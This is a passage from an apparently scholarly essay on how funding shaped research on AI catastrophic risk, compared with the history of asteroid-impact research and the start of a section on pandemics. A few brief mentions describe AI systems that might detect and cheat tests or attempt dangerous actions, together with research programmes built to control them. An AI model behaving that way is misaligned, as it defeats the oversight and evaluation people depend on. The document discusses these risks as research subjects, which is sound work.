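In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then an all-volunteer non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. The signatories included academics and the heads of AI research at several large companies. Elon Musk then promised $10 million. Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that Musk explained that leading researchers thought AI safety was important and that he agreed with them. Researchers had signed the letter before Musk promised the money, but signing did not oblige them to change their work.

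By the end of March, about 300 teams had applied for a total of about $100 million, according to *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015). FLI invited roughly the best quarter to write full proposals, and on 1 July it announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this after concluding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It described the programme as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on the subject.

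More than a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, was for a policy research centre under Nick Bostrom. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes a varied set of other projects. Seth Baum planned to map the ways people might build superhuman AI and estimate the probability of each step. Paul Christiano wanted systems to do what a human operator would have done if the operator had been involved. Other winners studied legal liability, jobs and autonomous weapons.

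Several computer scientists proposed work much closer to their existing specialities. Alex Aiken wrote that the future risks of AI were extremely hard to characterise, but that any AI system would probably contain complicated software that depended on advanced mathematics. He therefore proposed to prove that programs for reasoning about probabilities were correct. Stefano Ermon proposed probabilistic reasoning with guaranteed accuracy for machines such as self-driving cars. Both projects could make AI more reliable, but a researcher could have proposed either without having heard the argument that AI might cause a catastrophe.

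Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, won a grant to study how a learning system can recognise a situation its designers never anticipated, act cautiously and ask people for help. In a statement that Etopia News (2015) reproduced, he welcomed the programme on AAAI's behalf but complained that press coverage of AI's dangers was spreading misleading ideas. He later refused to answer AI Impacts' survey. Tegmark also distanced himself from science fiction, saying that the *Terminator* scenario was dangerous mainly because it "distracts from the real issues". The identity explanation predicts this care about respectability. Dietterich's example also shows that a researcher could take a safety grant without accepting the argument that had moved some of the donors.

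### New research or new descriptions

Two years later, the second donor, Open Philanthropy, reviewed the results. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) said that staff had become more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. Staff did not say how many of the 37 projects this described, and they avoided naming projects to protect reputations.

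By the staff's rough count, four projects seemed particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine more seemed promising and unlikely to have happened without the grants. Eight grants went to people or organisations within effective altruism who would probably have done similar work anyway, and some of the six projects on policy and strategy might also have gone ahead. On these figures, perhaps a third of the grants produced useful research that would not otherwise have existed. The staff had little confidence in these judgements because they had not evaluated the projects in depth. They were also assessing a programme they had helped to run.

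FLI also counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that the researchers had organised or attended. These totals do not show whether the grants changed the researchers' work, because a relabelled project produces papers too. Comparing the winners with applicants who narrowly lost would be a better test, but outsiders cannot do this because the rejected proposals are confidential.

The grants were also too small to test the incentive explanation properly. Many paid about $60,000 a year for three years, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. A professor offered that little has more reason to find an existing project that fits than to redirect a laboratory. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 stood a better chance. It also limited overheads, the share that a university takes for buildings and administration, to 15 per cent,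 while American universities often charge the government more than 50 per cent. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, and deep learning, then the most active part of AI, was under-represented among the winners.

### A centre at Berkeley and forty doctoral students

Stuart Russell had been warning about loss of control since 2013. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy granted the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI under his leadership. Open Philanthropy's staff understood that Russell would not announce such a centre without substantial new money. His collaborators included Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, and younger Berkeley roboticists such as Anca Dragan, a co-author of the off-switch game. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal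 of $11,955,246. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.

The incentive explanation fits this episode well, because Russell's beliefs stayed the same while new money allowed more people to work on the problem. But Open Philanthropy chose him because it knew of no comparably senior academic as focused on the danger, so his case cannot show how many other professors would have done the same with $5 million.

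Open Philanthropy also funded doctoral students directly. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists seven students, chosen from more than 180 applicants. By 2022 the programme had supported about forty students with about $8.6 million. Open Philanthropy gave the fellows what it called a "broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable, so they had less need than a professor with a grant to present a project as safety research.

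Applications to Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship rose from about 175 in 2019 to more than 380 in 2020, according to *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*, and reached 397 in 2021 for only four places. Students were therefore interested well before ChatGPT, although a generous fellowship will attract applicants whatever its subject. The selectors looked for an interest in the long-term effects of AI, so the programme probably helped people who were already concerned more often than it persuaded anyone. The Future of Life Institute has run doctoral fellowships on existential safety since 2021, but it is taking no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme.

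### The National Science Foundation's call

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is one of the main sources of grants for American computer scientists. In February 2023 it offered $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that learn from data, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of this. The negotiations took about a year and began before ChatGPT's release. Projects could receive up to $1.5 million each, enough to pay for several students.

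The programme description in NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. The closest it comes is "competently achieving unintended objectives", which it lists alongside prediction errors and crashes as an undesirable behaviour. The phrase covers both Wiener's bottle factory and a superhuman machine with the wrong goal. Someone worried about catastrophe would recognise the idea, but other readers would see an ordinary engineering fault.

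The NSF defined safety just as broadly. Its "notions of safety" included robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare events and reliability when people make mistakes, and it told applicants the list was not complete. The systems could be medical, financial or robotic. Researchers in control theory, formal verification and robust machine learning had been working on such problems for years and could apply without changing what they studied.

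The agency would not consider projects that made a system safer mainly by making it more accurate on standard tasks, so researchers could not relabel work on better image classifiers as safety research. Those who already studied robustness could still present their work that way. Applicants had to explain in plain English what they meant by safety, state their assumptions about the system's surroundings and describe how they would test the result.

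The NSF later announced 11 projects sharing $10.9 million, about what it had planned to spend in the first of the two years. At least five of them concern robots, vehicles, power grids or other autonomous systems. Their titles include "Safety under Distributional Shift in Learning-Enabled Power Systems" and "Guaranteed Tubes for Safe Learning across Autonomy Architectures". The second of these will design a system called "Data-enabled Simplex". Simplex is a 1990s design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more complicated one misbehaves.

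Two projects come closer to the concerns of people in AI safety. A Harvard team proposed mathematical assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour in the "Near and Long Term". Researchers at two other universities hoped to align AI systems with human values, among several other aims.

These researchers studied safety in the usual engineering sense, as the NSF had asked, and there is no sign that any of them misdescribed their work. It is less clear how much the work reduces catastrophic risk. A guarantee for a power grid holds under stated assumptions about the grid, whereas the catastrophe argument concerns systems capable enough to find ways around the assumptions of the people who control them. But a simple controller that can overrule a complicated one is also the kind of safeguard Selman recommended to colleagues after the AAAI panel.

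### Britain's Alignment Project

The British government has been much more direct about loss of control. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two challenges. The first is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions "even when they may attempt" them, and the second is to design systems that do not attempt them. A specialist in medical image recognition could not easily fit an existing project to either challenge.

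The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 full applications and funded 60. Total funding had reached £27 million by February 2026. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had separately committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme.

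Some of the new recipients came from outside computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, including what a system should be able to remember. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. They want to know whether a more predictable optimiser would make a model easier to steer towards safe behaviour.

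Silverstein had already developed this optimiser with a colleague, and the team will also test whether a related change to the model makes training faster and improves performance. This could be relabelling, or a researcher may have found a new use for an old method, as scientists often do. The important question is whether the team runs experiments on steering that it would not otherwise have run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a separate programme, in which the institute asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition addresses relabelling directly but is hard to enforce, because every applicant has a reason to claim to meet it.

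The response fits the incentive explanation better than the 2015 applications did, because the subject was narrower and grants of up to £1 million were large enough to pay for a change of research direction. But by 2025 there was far more evidence about how AI systems misbehave, so some applicants may have changed their minds before they knew about the grants. How long the money will last is uncertain. The institute had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely, while promising other academic grants.

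### AI Forge

In June 2026 the US government announced a programme that treats some of the same problems as matters of national security. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes it as a joint effort by the NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on AI testing and standards. The programme covers interpretability (making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people), control, and resistance to deliberate attack. The NSF had ruled out the last of these in 2023, which suggests that the definition of safety research depends partly on the funder.

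The agenda contains many ideas from AI safety. DARPA wants researchers to prevent "goal misspecification", build secure enclosures for AI agents that may be untrustworthy, and design tests that an agent cannot cheat by detecting that it is being tested. One stated aim is to keep meaningful human control over future, more capable systems. However, DARPA gives military reasons for this work, which do not depend on expecting human extinction. Soldiers and intelligence officers need systems that follow orders, protect secrets and work under attack.

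DARPA argues that industry has left the problems "underfunded and under-explored" because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This resembles the incentive explanation for academic neglect, but applies to companies. Yet eight leading AI companies, along with officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, helped to choose the problems at a workshop in January 2026. The programme offers university researchers access to the companies' models in return for work on them.

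GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website of the programme's forum, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects. In the first cycle, each university could submit one proposal, for at most $1.5 million and twelve months' work, and only citizens and permanent residents could lead a project. A year gives a professor little time to enter a new subject, so the programme will probably favour people who already work on something similar. In University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, the research office asks staff for existing work that "aligns with the program's focus areas". This is normal administration and not evidence of relabelling, because the agencies had asked universities what they could already do, but it shows that proposals are likely to come from people with existing work in those areas.

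### What companies pay for

Technology companies have long supported university AI research through grants, fellowships and joint appointments. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined the careers of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of the professors whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The paper compared this funding with the tobacco industry's support for academic research. The comparison is a reason for suspicion, but a financial tie does not show that a professor chose different research questions because of the money.

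The evidence is better on which subjects companies favour. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) analysed the topics of AI papers posted online. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones and had more influence on later work. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needed large amounts of data and computing power, and did less on the social and ethical effects of AI. Companies may pull the field towards their own interests, or they may have recognised earlier than universities which methods would work. Either way, someone who wanted to study harm of any kind had less reason to expect industry support.

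Companies have paid for some research on AI's harms. In 2019 Amazon and the NSF each offered up to $10 million over three years for university research on fairness in AI. This programme was as large as the one on safe learning systems and began four years earlier. It complicates the distraction critique, at least for the NSF, which was already funding work on present harms. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler criticised the programme in a *Nature* article headlined "Don't let industry write the rules for AI".

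OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic also contributed. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese of OpenAI says the company wants independent teams to test different assumptions and approaches. Companies may sincerely want this and still prefer research that makes their products more reliable over research that might show they should not build those products.

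Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives an example of funders' influence in AI safety. Many young researchers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called this enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers associated with them. Two academics who study language models explained its appeal more light-heartedly: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." These are opinions, and Hendrycks leads an organisation with a rival agenda, but they suggest that academics respond to safety funding much as they do to any other funding.

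### Whether a few donors created the demand

Critics object that a handful of rich people created demand for research on one kind of risk. Musk paid for most of the first grants, and Moskovitz and Tuna's money supported the Berkeley centre, the doctoral students and a quarter of the NSF programme. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, which it also funds. If a few other donors had spent as much on research into surveillance or low-paid data work, universities might now have centres for those subjects instead. In Hess's account of undone science, elites decide what researchers study, and on the critics' view AI safety is the subject they chose.

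The donors may also have influenced public agencies. Open Philanthropy reported that an NSF official had contacted Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter, and that Russell had then argued for language similar to FLI's in an earlier NSF call for proposals. It concluded that academics like him might influence government funders more than it had expected. Christiano, who won one of FLI's grants in 2015, later became head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Government support may therefore not be wholly independent evidence that AI safety deserved support.

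Donors reply that they paid because no public funder would. This was largely true in 2016, when Open Philanthropy knew of no one else likely to give the Berkeley centre substantial money soon. But the American agency DARPA was already supporting Russell's research with about $280,000, though perhaps not for the reason that mattered most to him, and he was applying to the NSF for a further $7 million to $10 million. Even if public funders had refused, that would not have shown they were wrong, since a panel of experts might sensibly have preferred problems on which it expected progress.

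Donors' preferences have also moved towards what universities already reward. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million, including start-up money for new professors, for work in 21 areas. Most of the areas its staff were keenest to fund involve experiments on existing language models. The staff set a higher bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. These subjects are the closest to the original catastrophe argument and the hardest to turn into conference papers.

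The later government programmes suggest that demand for this research does not depend on a few donors. Defence agencies have their own reasons to want AI systems that obey, and the companies at DARPA's workshop had products to protect. But these agencies committed their money after AI had become powerful and commercially important, so their support is little evidence of whether they should have funded the same research in 2010.

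## Asteroid impact: how astronomers came to take a rare catastrophe seriously

Astronomers were also slow to study a catastrophe that nobody had experienced, but they could estimate how likely it was. Some asteroids cross the Earth's path, and one about two kilometres wide could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world. Specialists had a reasonable estimate of this danger by 1981, yet NASA did not commit to finding the large asteroids until 1998.

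In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), the planetary scientist Clark Chapman describes the delay as someone who attended many of the important meetings and co-wrote some of the main papers. He had no funding to study asteroid and comet impacts, and he thought many other hazards, mostly medical, accidental or related to war, deserved more urgent attention.

### From scattered warnings to the Snowmass workshop

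Astronomers found the first asteroid in 1801 but did not find one that crossed the Earth's orbit until 1932. In 1941 Fletcher Watson of Harvard warned of what would happen if an asteroid a few miles wide hit the Earth. Other eminent scientists repeated the warning in 1949 and 1957, and in 1973 the Nobel laureate Harold Urey suggested that impacts might explain mass extinctions. Like the early warnings about AI, these remarks did not lead to a body of research. In the late 1960s a class of engineering students at MIT worked out how to stop an asteroid on a collision course, but Chapman writes that their study "led nowhere". Novelists and film-makers took up the subject in the 1970s.

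For more than a century, most astronomers thought asteroid collisions were too rare to worry about, according to *Inside NASA’s Mission to Defend Earth From Deadly Asteroids* (Zaleski, 2025). Most scientists also attributed Meteor Crater in Arizona to a volcano until the geologist Eugene Shoemaker found coesite there, a mineral that forms under the sudden pressure of an impact or a nuclear explosion. Spacecraft then photographed craters on Mars and Mercury, and astronauts brought back rocks from the Moon. By dating the rocks and counting the craters, scientists could calculate how often large objects had struck the Earth and the Moon.

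In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* about a layer of clay laid down when the dinosaurs died out. The clay was rich in iridium, a metal rare on Earth but common in asteroids. They concluded that an asteroid about six miles wide had caused the extinction. Most scientists other than palaeontologists came to agree over the next decade, and in 1991 geologists identified the crater, buried in Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula.

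In July 1981, Shoemaker chaired a NASA workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, on the present-day danger from asteroids. Chapman found no evidence that the Alvarez paper had prompted the workshop. Astronomers, geologists, engineers and military experts discussed how to find dangerous asteroids and how to destroy one with nuclear explosives. Chapman was in a small group that estimated the risk in terms that people could compare with other natural hazards.

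The participants wrote a 90-page draft report, which NASA intended to publish but never did. Some people suspected NASA of burying it because of the nuclear proposals. Chapman later interviewed Shoemaker, some of the participants and the NASA official responsible, and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished the report. The final report of the AAAI panel on AI also never appeared, and the reason may have been just as ordinary.

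### Working out the risk

In *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, Chapman (2003) estimated the chance of impacts of different sizes somewhere in the world this century.

| Diameter of asteroid or comet | Chance this century | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|
| Over 30 m | 40% | Shock wave flattens trees and wooden buildings within 10 km |
| Over 100 m | 1% | Explosion larger than any hydrogen bomb devastates a region |
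| Over 300 m | 0.2% | Devastation across an area the size of a small nation, or an unprecedented tsunami |
| Over 1 km | 0.02% | Destruction of a whole region, perhaps with a worldwide climate shock |
| Over 3 km | Under 0.002% | Civilisation collapses and most people die |

To compare such events with familiar dangers, astronomers multiply how often they happen by how many people they would kill. David Morrison, a NASA astronomer who often wrote with Chapman, gives the frequency. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, expects an impact large enough for a global disaster once or twice per million years. Sagan and Ostro (1994) thought that such an impact would probably kill more than a billion people. One impact per million years, with a billion deaths, gives an average of:

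1,000,000,000 deaths ÷ 1,000,000 years = 1,000 deaths per year

Two impacts per million years would double the average toll to 2,000 deaths a year. For each of the roughly 6.4 billion people alive in 2005, that is an annual risk of about one in three million. Morrison's own estimate is one in a million, or perhaps two or three times lower, and he compares one in a million to the risk of dying on a return flight. Chapman compared the average toll to that of earthquakes or airline crashes.

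Most of this risk comes from the largest impacts. Asteroids less than a kilometre wide strike far more often, but a NASA team estimated their average toll on land at only a few dozen deaths a year, so it made sense to look for the largest asteroids first.

An average of 1,000 deaths a year is an odd figure, because in almost every year the number is zero. Morrison thought it would mean little to most people, and that society needed to know when and where the next impact would happen. Astronomers could find this out, because an asteroid's orbit is usually predictable for a century or more, and one that is going to hit the Earth will normally pass close by many times first. If they found 90 per cent of the large asteroids and none was on course for the Earth, they could rule out most of the risk for the next century. If one was on course, people would probably have decades to deflect it.

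Scientists could check the frequency of impacts in two ways, by counting craters and by counting asteroids through telescopes. By 1990, according to Chapman, the estimates were robust and differed little from those of earlier decades. The figures were still open to dispute. In 1998 Chapman put the chance of an impact by an object more than a kilometre wide at one in 1,000 per century, and in 2003 he put it at one in 5,000. Nobody had observed what the dust from such an impact would do to the climate. But anyone who rejected the argument had to explain what was wrong with the counts, and even if the estimates were five or ten times too high, the danger would have justified an inexpensive search.

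### Journals, conferences and grants

In spring 1988 Chapman and Morrison submitted an abstract to a major conference about the extinction of the dinosaurs. Their subject was the present-day impact hazard. The organisers rejected the abstract, partly because they feared it would distort rational discussion of the extinctions. Chapman and Morrison appealed, arguing that scientists from so many disciplines needed to hear about the danger. The organisers then let them put up a poster but not give a talk.

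The organisers were protecting a new and disputed theory from association with a more sensational subject, which is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense. They may have had a sound practical reason, since many palaeontologists still rejected the theory and talk of the end of civilisation would not have helped to persuade them. But they could hardly have thought that large impacts never happen, because their conference was largely about one. A past impact implies that another is possible, so they were excluding a consequence of the theory their speakers had come to discuss.

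The first technical article on the hazard in a peer-reviewed journal appeared in 1992, eleven years after Snowmass. Chapman and Morrison submitted a fuller one to *Science*, where the editors rejected it without sending it for review, for reasons "never satisfactorily explained to us". *Nature* published it in early 1994. Leading journals reject many papers this way, so the decision doesn't prove prejudice, but since *Nature* accepted the paper, poor quality alone can't explain it.

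Astronomers called the public's usual reaction the "giggle factor". When US Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists made fun of him. In Lyman (2003), *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists*, an official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development still calls it "the biggest barrier". On the identity explanation, ridicule should fade when respected insiders speak. In this case it continued despite more than twenty years of warnings from leading planetary scientists, apparently because the subject itself sounded absurd.

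Wesley Huntress, who ran NASA's space science, did as little about asteroids as he could. Chapman says Huntress saw the subject as competing with the basic research he favoured. In 1992 NASA had invited proposals to improve its asteroid searches, reportedly with $1.5 million to spend, but by the time it allocated the money a year later, less than $500,000 was left. Planetary astronomers who competed for grants from the same small programme, worth about $10 million a year, also thought that looking for dangerous asteroids was not basic research and did not belong there. They had a point, since finding more asteroids serves a practical purpose and seldom changes a theory.

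This is good evidence for the incentive explanation. Chapman attributes the resistance to a preference for other research, and nothing in his account suggests that Huntress or the rival astronomers had found a mistake in the risk estimates. Private donors provided some of the missing funding, as they did for AI safety two decades later. They paid for most of Spacewatch, a search programme at the University of Arizona, and NASA paid for a quarter.

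### Spaceguard and the weapons scientists

Politicians were more receptive than NASA. In 1990, after lobbying by the aerospace engineers' professional society, a House of Representatives committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect or destroy them. Morrison chaired the first study, *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), named after a programme in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. His group proposed six telescopes around the world, costing $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, or about $300 million over 25 years. In that time, they would find 90 per cent of the Earth-crossing asteroids more than a kilometre wide. NASA expected a nearly complete census to take several centuries at the existing rate of discovery.

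The second study centred on a workshop at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, in January 1992. The laboratory's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception workshop* covers ways to track, deflect and destroy asteroids. The participants included Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, and his colleague Lowell Wood. Both supported the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to shoot down enemy missiles that had lost much of its purpose when the Cold War ended.

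Wood had argued that very small asteroids, which arrive often, were a serious danger. Chapman calls this analysis technically flawed, because such objects burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. The mistake mattered because many of the weapons scientists had come with plans to use missile defences against small, fast objects that appear without warning, much as missiles do. Such defences aren't needed against a large asteroid that astronomers have tracked for decades. Teller also wanted to practise by deflecting a harmless asteroid with a bomb.

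Journalists became suspicious because the organisers kept them out. *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Some critics suspected that astronomers wanted money for telescopes. NASA sent Congress short, diluted reports on both studies in 1993, printed very few copies and issued no press release.

In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, holds the astronomers partly responsible for this alliance. She argues that they had turned asteroids from objects of study into a threat from which technology would save the world. Such a story had to end with a weapon, she argues, and this drew the astronomers towards weapons designers. In her view, fiction had shaped the science, and the science then helped to make weapons in space seem legitimate.

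Much in Chapman's account fits this. The scientists at Snowmass were discussing nuclear explosives more than ten years before the Los Alamos workshop. Morrison's group named its survey after one in a novel, and Morrison later wrote a book chapter with Teller. Even in 2022, Making Science Public's *asteroids angst amazement and avarice* quoted the head of NASA saying that a successful deflection test "felt like a movie plot".

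Other parts of the account fit less well. Astronomers at Los Alamos told the weapons scientists that small asteroids posed no significant danger, and Chapman refused to be named as a co-author of the workshop's report. At Snowmass, the geochemist George Wetherill had already worried that proposals for nuclear weapons in space would make the Cold War more dangerous. Carl Sagan, the astronomer and broadcaster, feared that anyone who could steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it, and wondered whether scientists should look for asteroids at all. Astronomers who did cooperate with the armed forces also had a practical reason: the Air Force had telescopes, and military programmes contributed to most discoveries in early 1998.

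Chapman belongs to the group that Mellor criticises and has a reason to stress its reluctance. Both accounts can be true if the astronomers' warnings attracted weapons scientists whose company many astronomers disliked. Mellor's argument is strongest on the choice of remedy, where the astronomers' language of threat and defence made a military answer seem natural. It doesn't affect the estimate of how often asteroids hit the Earth, which is based on craters and orbits.

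### The comet, the search and the money

In July 1994 the fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter. Shoemaker, his wife Carolyn and the astronomer David Levy had discovered the comet the year before. The impacts made headlines for a week and left black marks as large as the Earth, which people could see through small telescopes at home. Scientists learned something about the effects of large impacts but little about how often they happen on Earth, since objects hit Jupiter at least a thousand times more often. Yet many people who had not been persuaded by calculations took the danger seriously after seeing the impacts, much as many did with AI after ChatGPT. Lindley Johnson, who went on to lead NASA's work on asteroid defence, told Zaleski that it was "definitely a wake-up call".

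Congress asked NASA for a search plan before the last fragments of the comet had hit. A committee under Shoemaker took about a year to produce one. By then better detectors had made searching cheaper, and the committee thought $60 million over ten years would be enough to find two-thirds of the threatening objects. But the public had lost interest in the comet, the Republicans had taken control of Congress, and some of the staff who cared about the subject had left. NASA advised against starting the search because its budget was tight, and Congress held no hearings on the plan.

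A false alarm revived the issue in March 1998. Astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028, and corrected this the next day. In May, shortly before the release of two Hollywood films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, members of both parties criticised NASA at a House hearing for neglecting the danger. NASA promised the House science committee that within ten years it would find at least 90 per cent of asteroids a kilometre or more across. It reached 90 per cent by the end of 2010. Science fiction had helped to make the subject ridiculous, but Chapman thought that the two films were also beginning to force people to take it seriously.

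NASA met its goal on a budget of about $4 million a year. The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), a review of NASA's official history, explains how the budget eventually grew. In 2010 the Obama administration decided to send astronauts to a near-Earth asteroid. The mission made little progress, but it raised the search budget to $40 million by 2014. By 2022 NASA was spending about $150 million a year on what it now called planetary defence. Spending grew without any discovery that asteroids were more dangerous than scientists had thought. In 2005 Morrison had called the search for large asteroids a "no brainer", but noted that people had not seen it that way when his group proposed it.

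### Testing the defences

In 2005 Congress gave NASA a harder goal, to find asteroids at least 140 metres across, which could devastate a region but not end civilisation. On 26 September 2022, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and posed no danger to the Earth. The mission cost $325 million and used no explosives. It shortened the asteroid's orbit by about 33 minutes, far more than it needed to count as a success. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) describes the first close pictures of the result, taken by the European spacecraft Hera, which arrived in November. They show a crater the size of a stadium across one side of Dimorphos.

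The asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the warning system. A telescope network spotted it on 27 December 2024, and astronomers calculated that the asteroid, about 60 metres wide, might hit the Earth in 2032 with about 500 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, somewhere along a path that included Bogotá, Lagos and Mumbai. The probability of impact passed 1 per cent on 27 January 2025. According to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026), the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning two days later. Governments had set up the network after an undetected asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured some 1,600 people.

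By mid-February the probability had risen to 3.1 per cent, the highest that astronomers had ever calculated for an asteroid of that size. Such a rise is normal and does not mean that the asteroid has changed course. Early observations leave a wide range of possible paths, and the Earth takes up a small part of it. As new observations narrow the range, the Earth takes up a larger share and the probability rises, until the range no longer includes the Earth and the probability drops sharply, as it did within days. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

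The 2024 YR4 episode went much better than the false alarm of 1998, because astronomers had agreed in advance whom to tell and at what probability of impact. Governments are less prepared to act on a warning. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026) argue in *Enabling planetary defense* that 2024 YR4 showed the need for international agreements that are ready to use.

The search is far from complete. ESA counts 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids, including 2,698 found since January 2026, a few hundred behind the previous year's pace. NASA estimates that about 50 near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide and 14,000 over 140 metres wide remain undiscovered. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find many of them, was due to launch in 2026, but cuts in NASA's 2023 budget proposal delayed it by at least two years.

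### Asteroids and AI compared

A conference rejected an abstract on asteroid impacts, a journal refused to review a paper and the public laughed, although the astronomers' argument was sound and unusually easy to check. Similar treatment of AI risk is therefore weaker evidence of a poor argument than it may seem, though the asteroid case doesn't show that the argument about AI is sound.

Planetary scientists accepted the danger during the 1980s as the evidence accumulated, which fits the judgement explanation. Substantial funding came some twenty years later, for reasons that had little to do with evidence. A lack of grants for AI safety in 2010 is therefore weak evidence of what computer scientists believed about the danger from AI.

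The two cases differ most in their evidence. There is no record of past cases from which to estimate how often people lose control of advanced AI. Anyone with the observations could calculate the 3.1 per cent chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, and more observations were certain to settle whether it would. The surveyed AI researchers' median of 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome is based on opinion, and no agreed observation would reduce it to zero. Astronomers already had in 1981 the kind of evidence that some computer scientists wanted before they changed their research.

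Astronomers also had an obvious first task, a search that cost little, could begin with existing telescopes, and would be useful whatever it found. Asteroids do not change their behaviour when watched, as the AI systems in the catastrophe argument might if they recognised a test. Sagan's worry about deflection does have a counterpart in AI, because a technique that makes a system obey its owner also makes it more useful to an owner with bad intentions.

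Finally, the people who look for asteroids do not create the hazard or profit from it, except perhaps by gaining a telescope or a grant, as critics of the Los Alamos workshop suspected. Many AI researchers build the systems that might cause a catastrophe, and some earn a great deal from them. An astronomer who accepted the asteroid danger risked losing some grant money to a search programme, whereas an AI researcher who accepts the danger of AI may have to ask whether to continue the research at all. If the astronomers' small conflict of interest helped to delay a cheap search by more than a decade, the larger one in AI could have had at least as much effect.

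## Pandemic preparedness: an accepted risk that still went underfunded

Pandemics had few of the disadvantages that made asteroids and AI hard to take seriously. Influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, so nobody had to infer the danger from craters or arguments about future machines. Epidemiologists and virologists could make a career of studying outbreaks without being ridiculed. Governments still lost interest in preparation after each outbreak. Researchers in these fields also had two disputes that resemble those in AI more closely, one over how COVID-19 spreads and the other over experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

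### The warning of September 2019

In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board to check how ready the world was for a health emergency. In its first annual report, *A World at Risk*, published on 18 September 2019, the board warned that a global pandemic could kill up to 80 million people and wipe out 5 per cent of the world economy. A pandemic that killed 80 million people once a century would average 800,000 deaths a year, at least 400 times the annual toll that astronomers had calculated for large asteroids.

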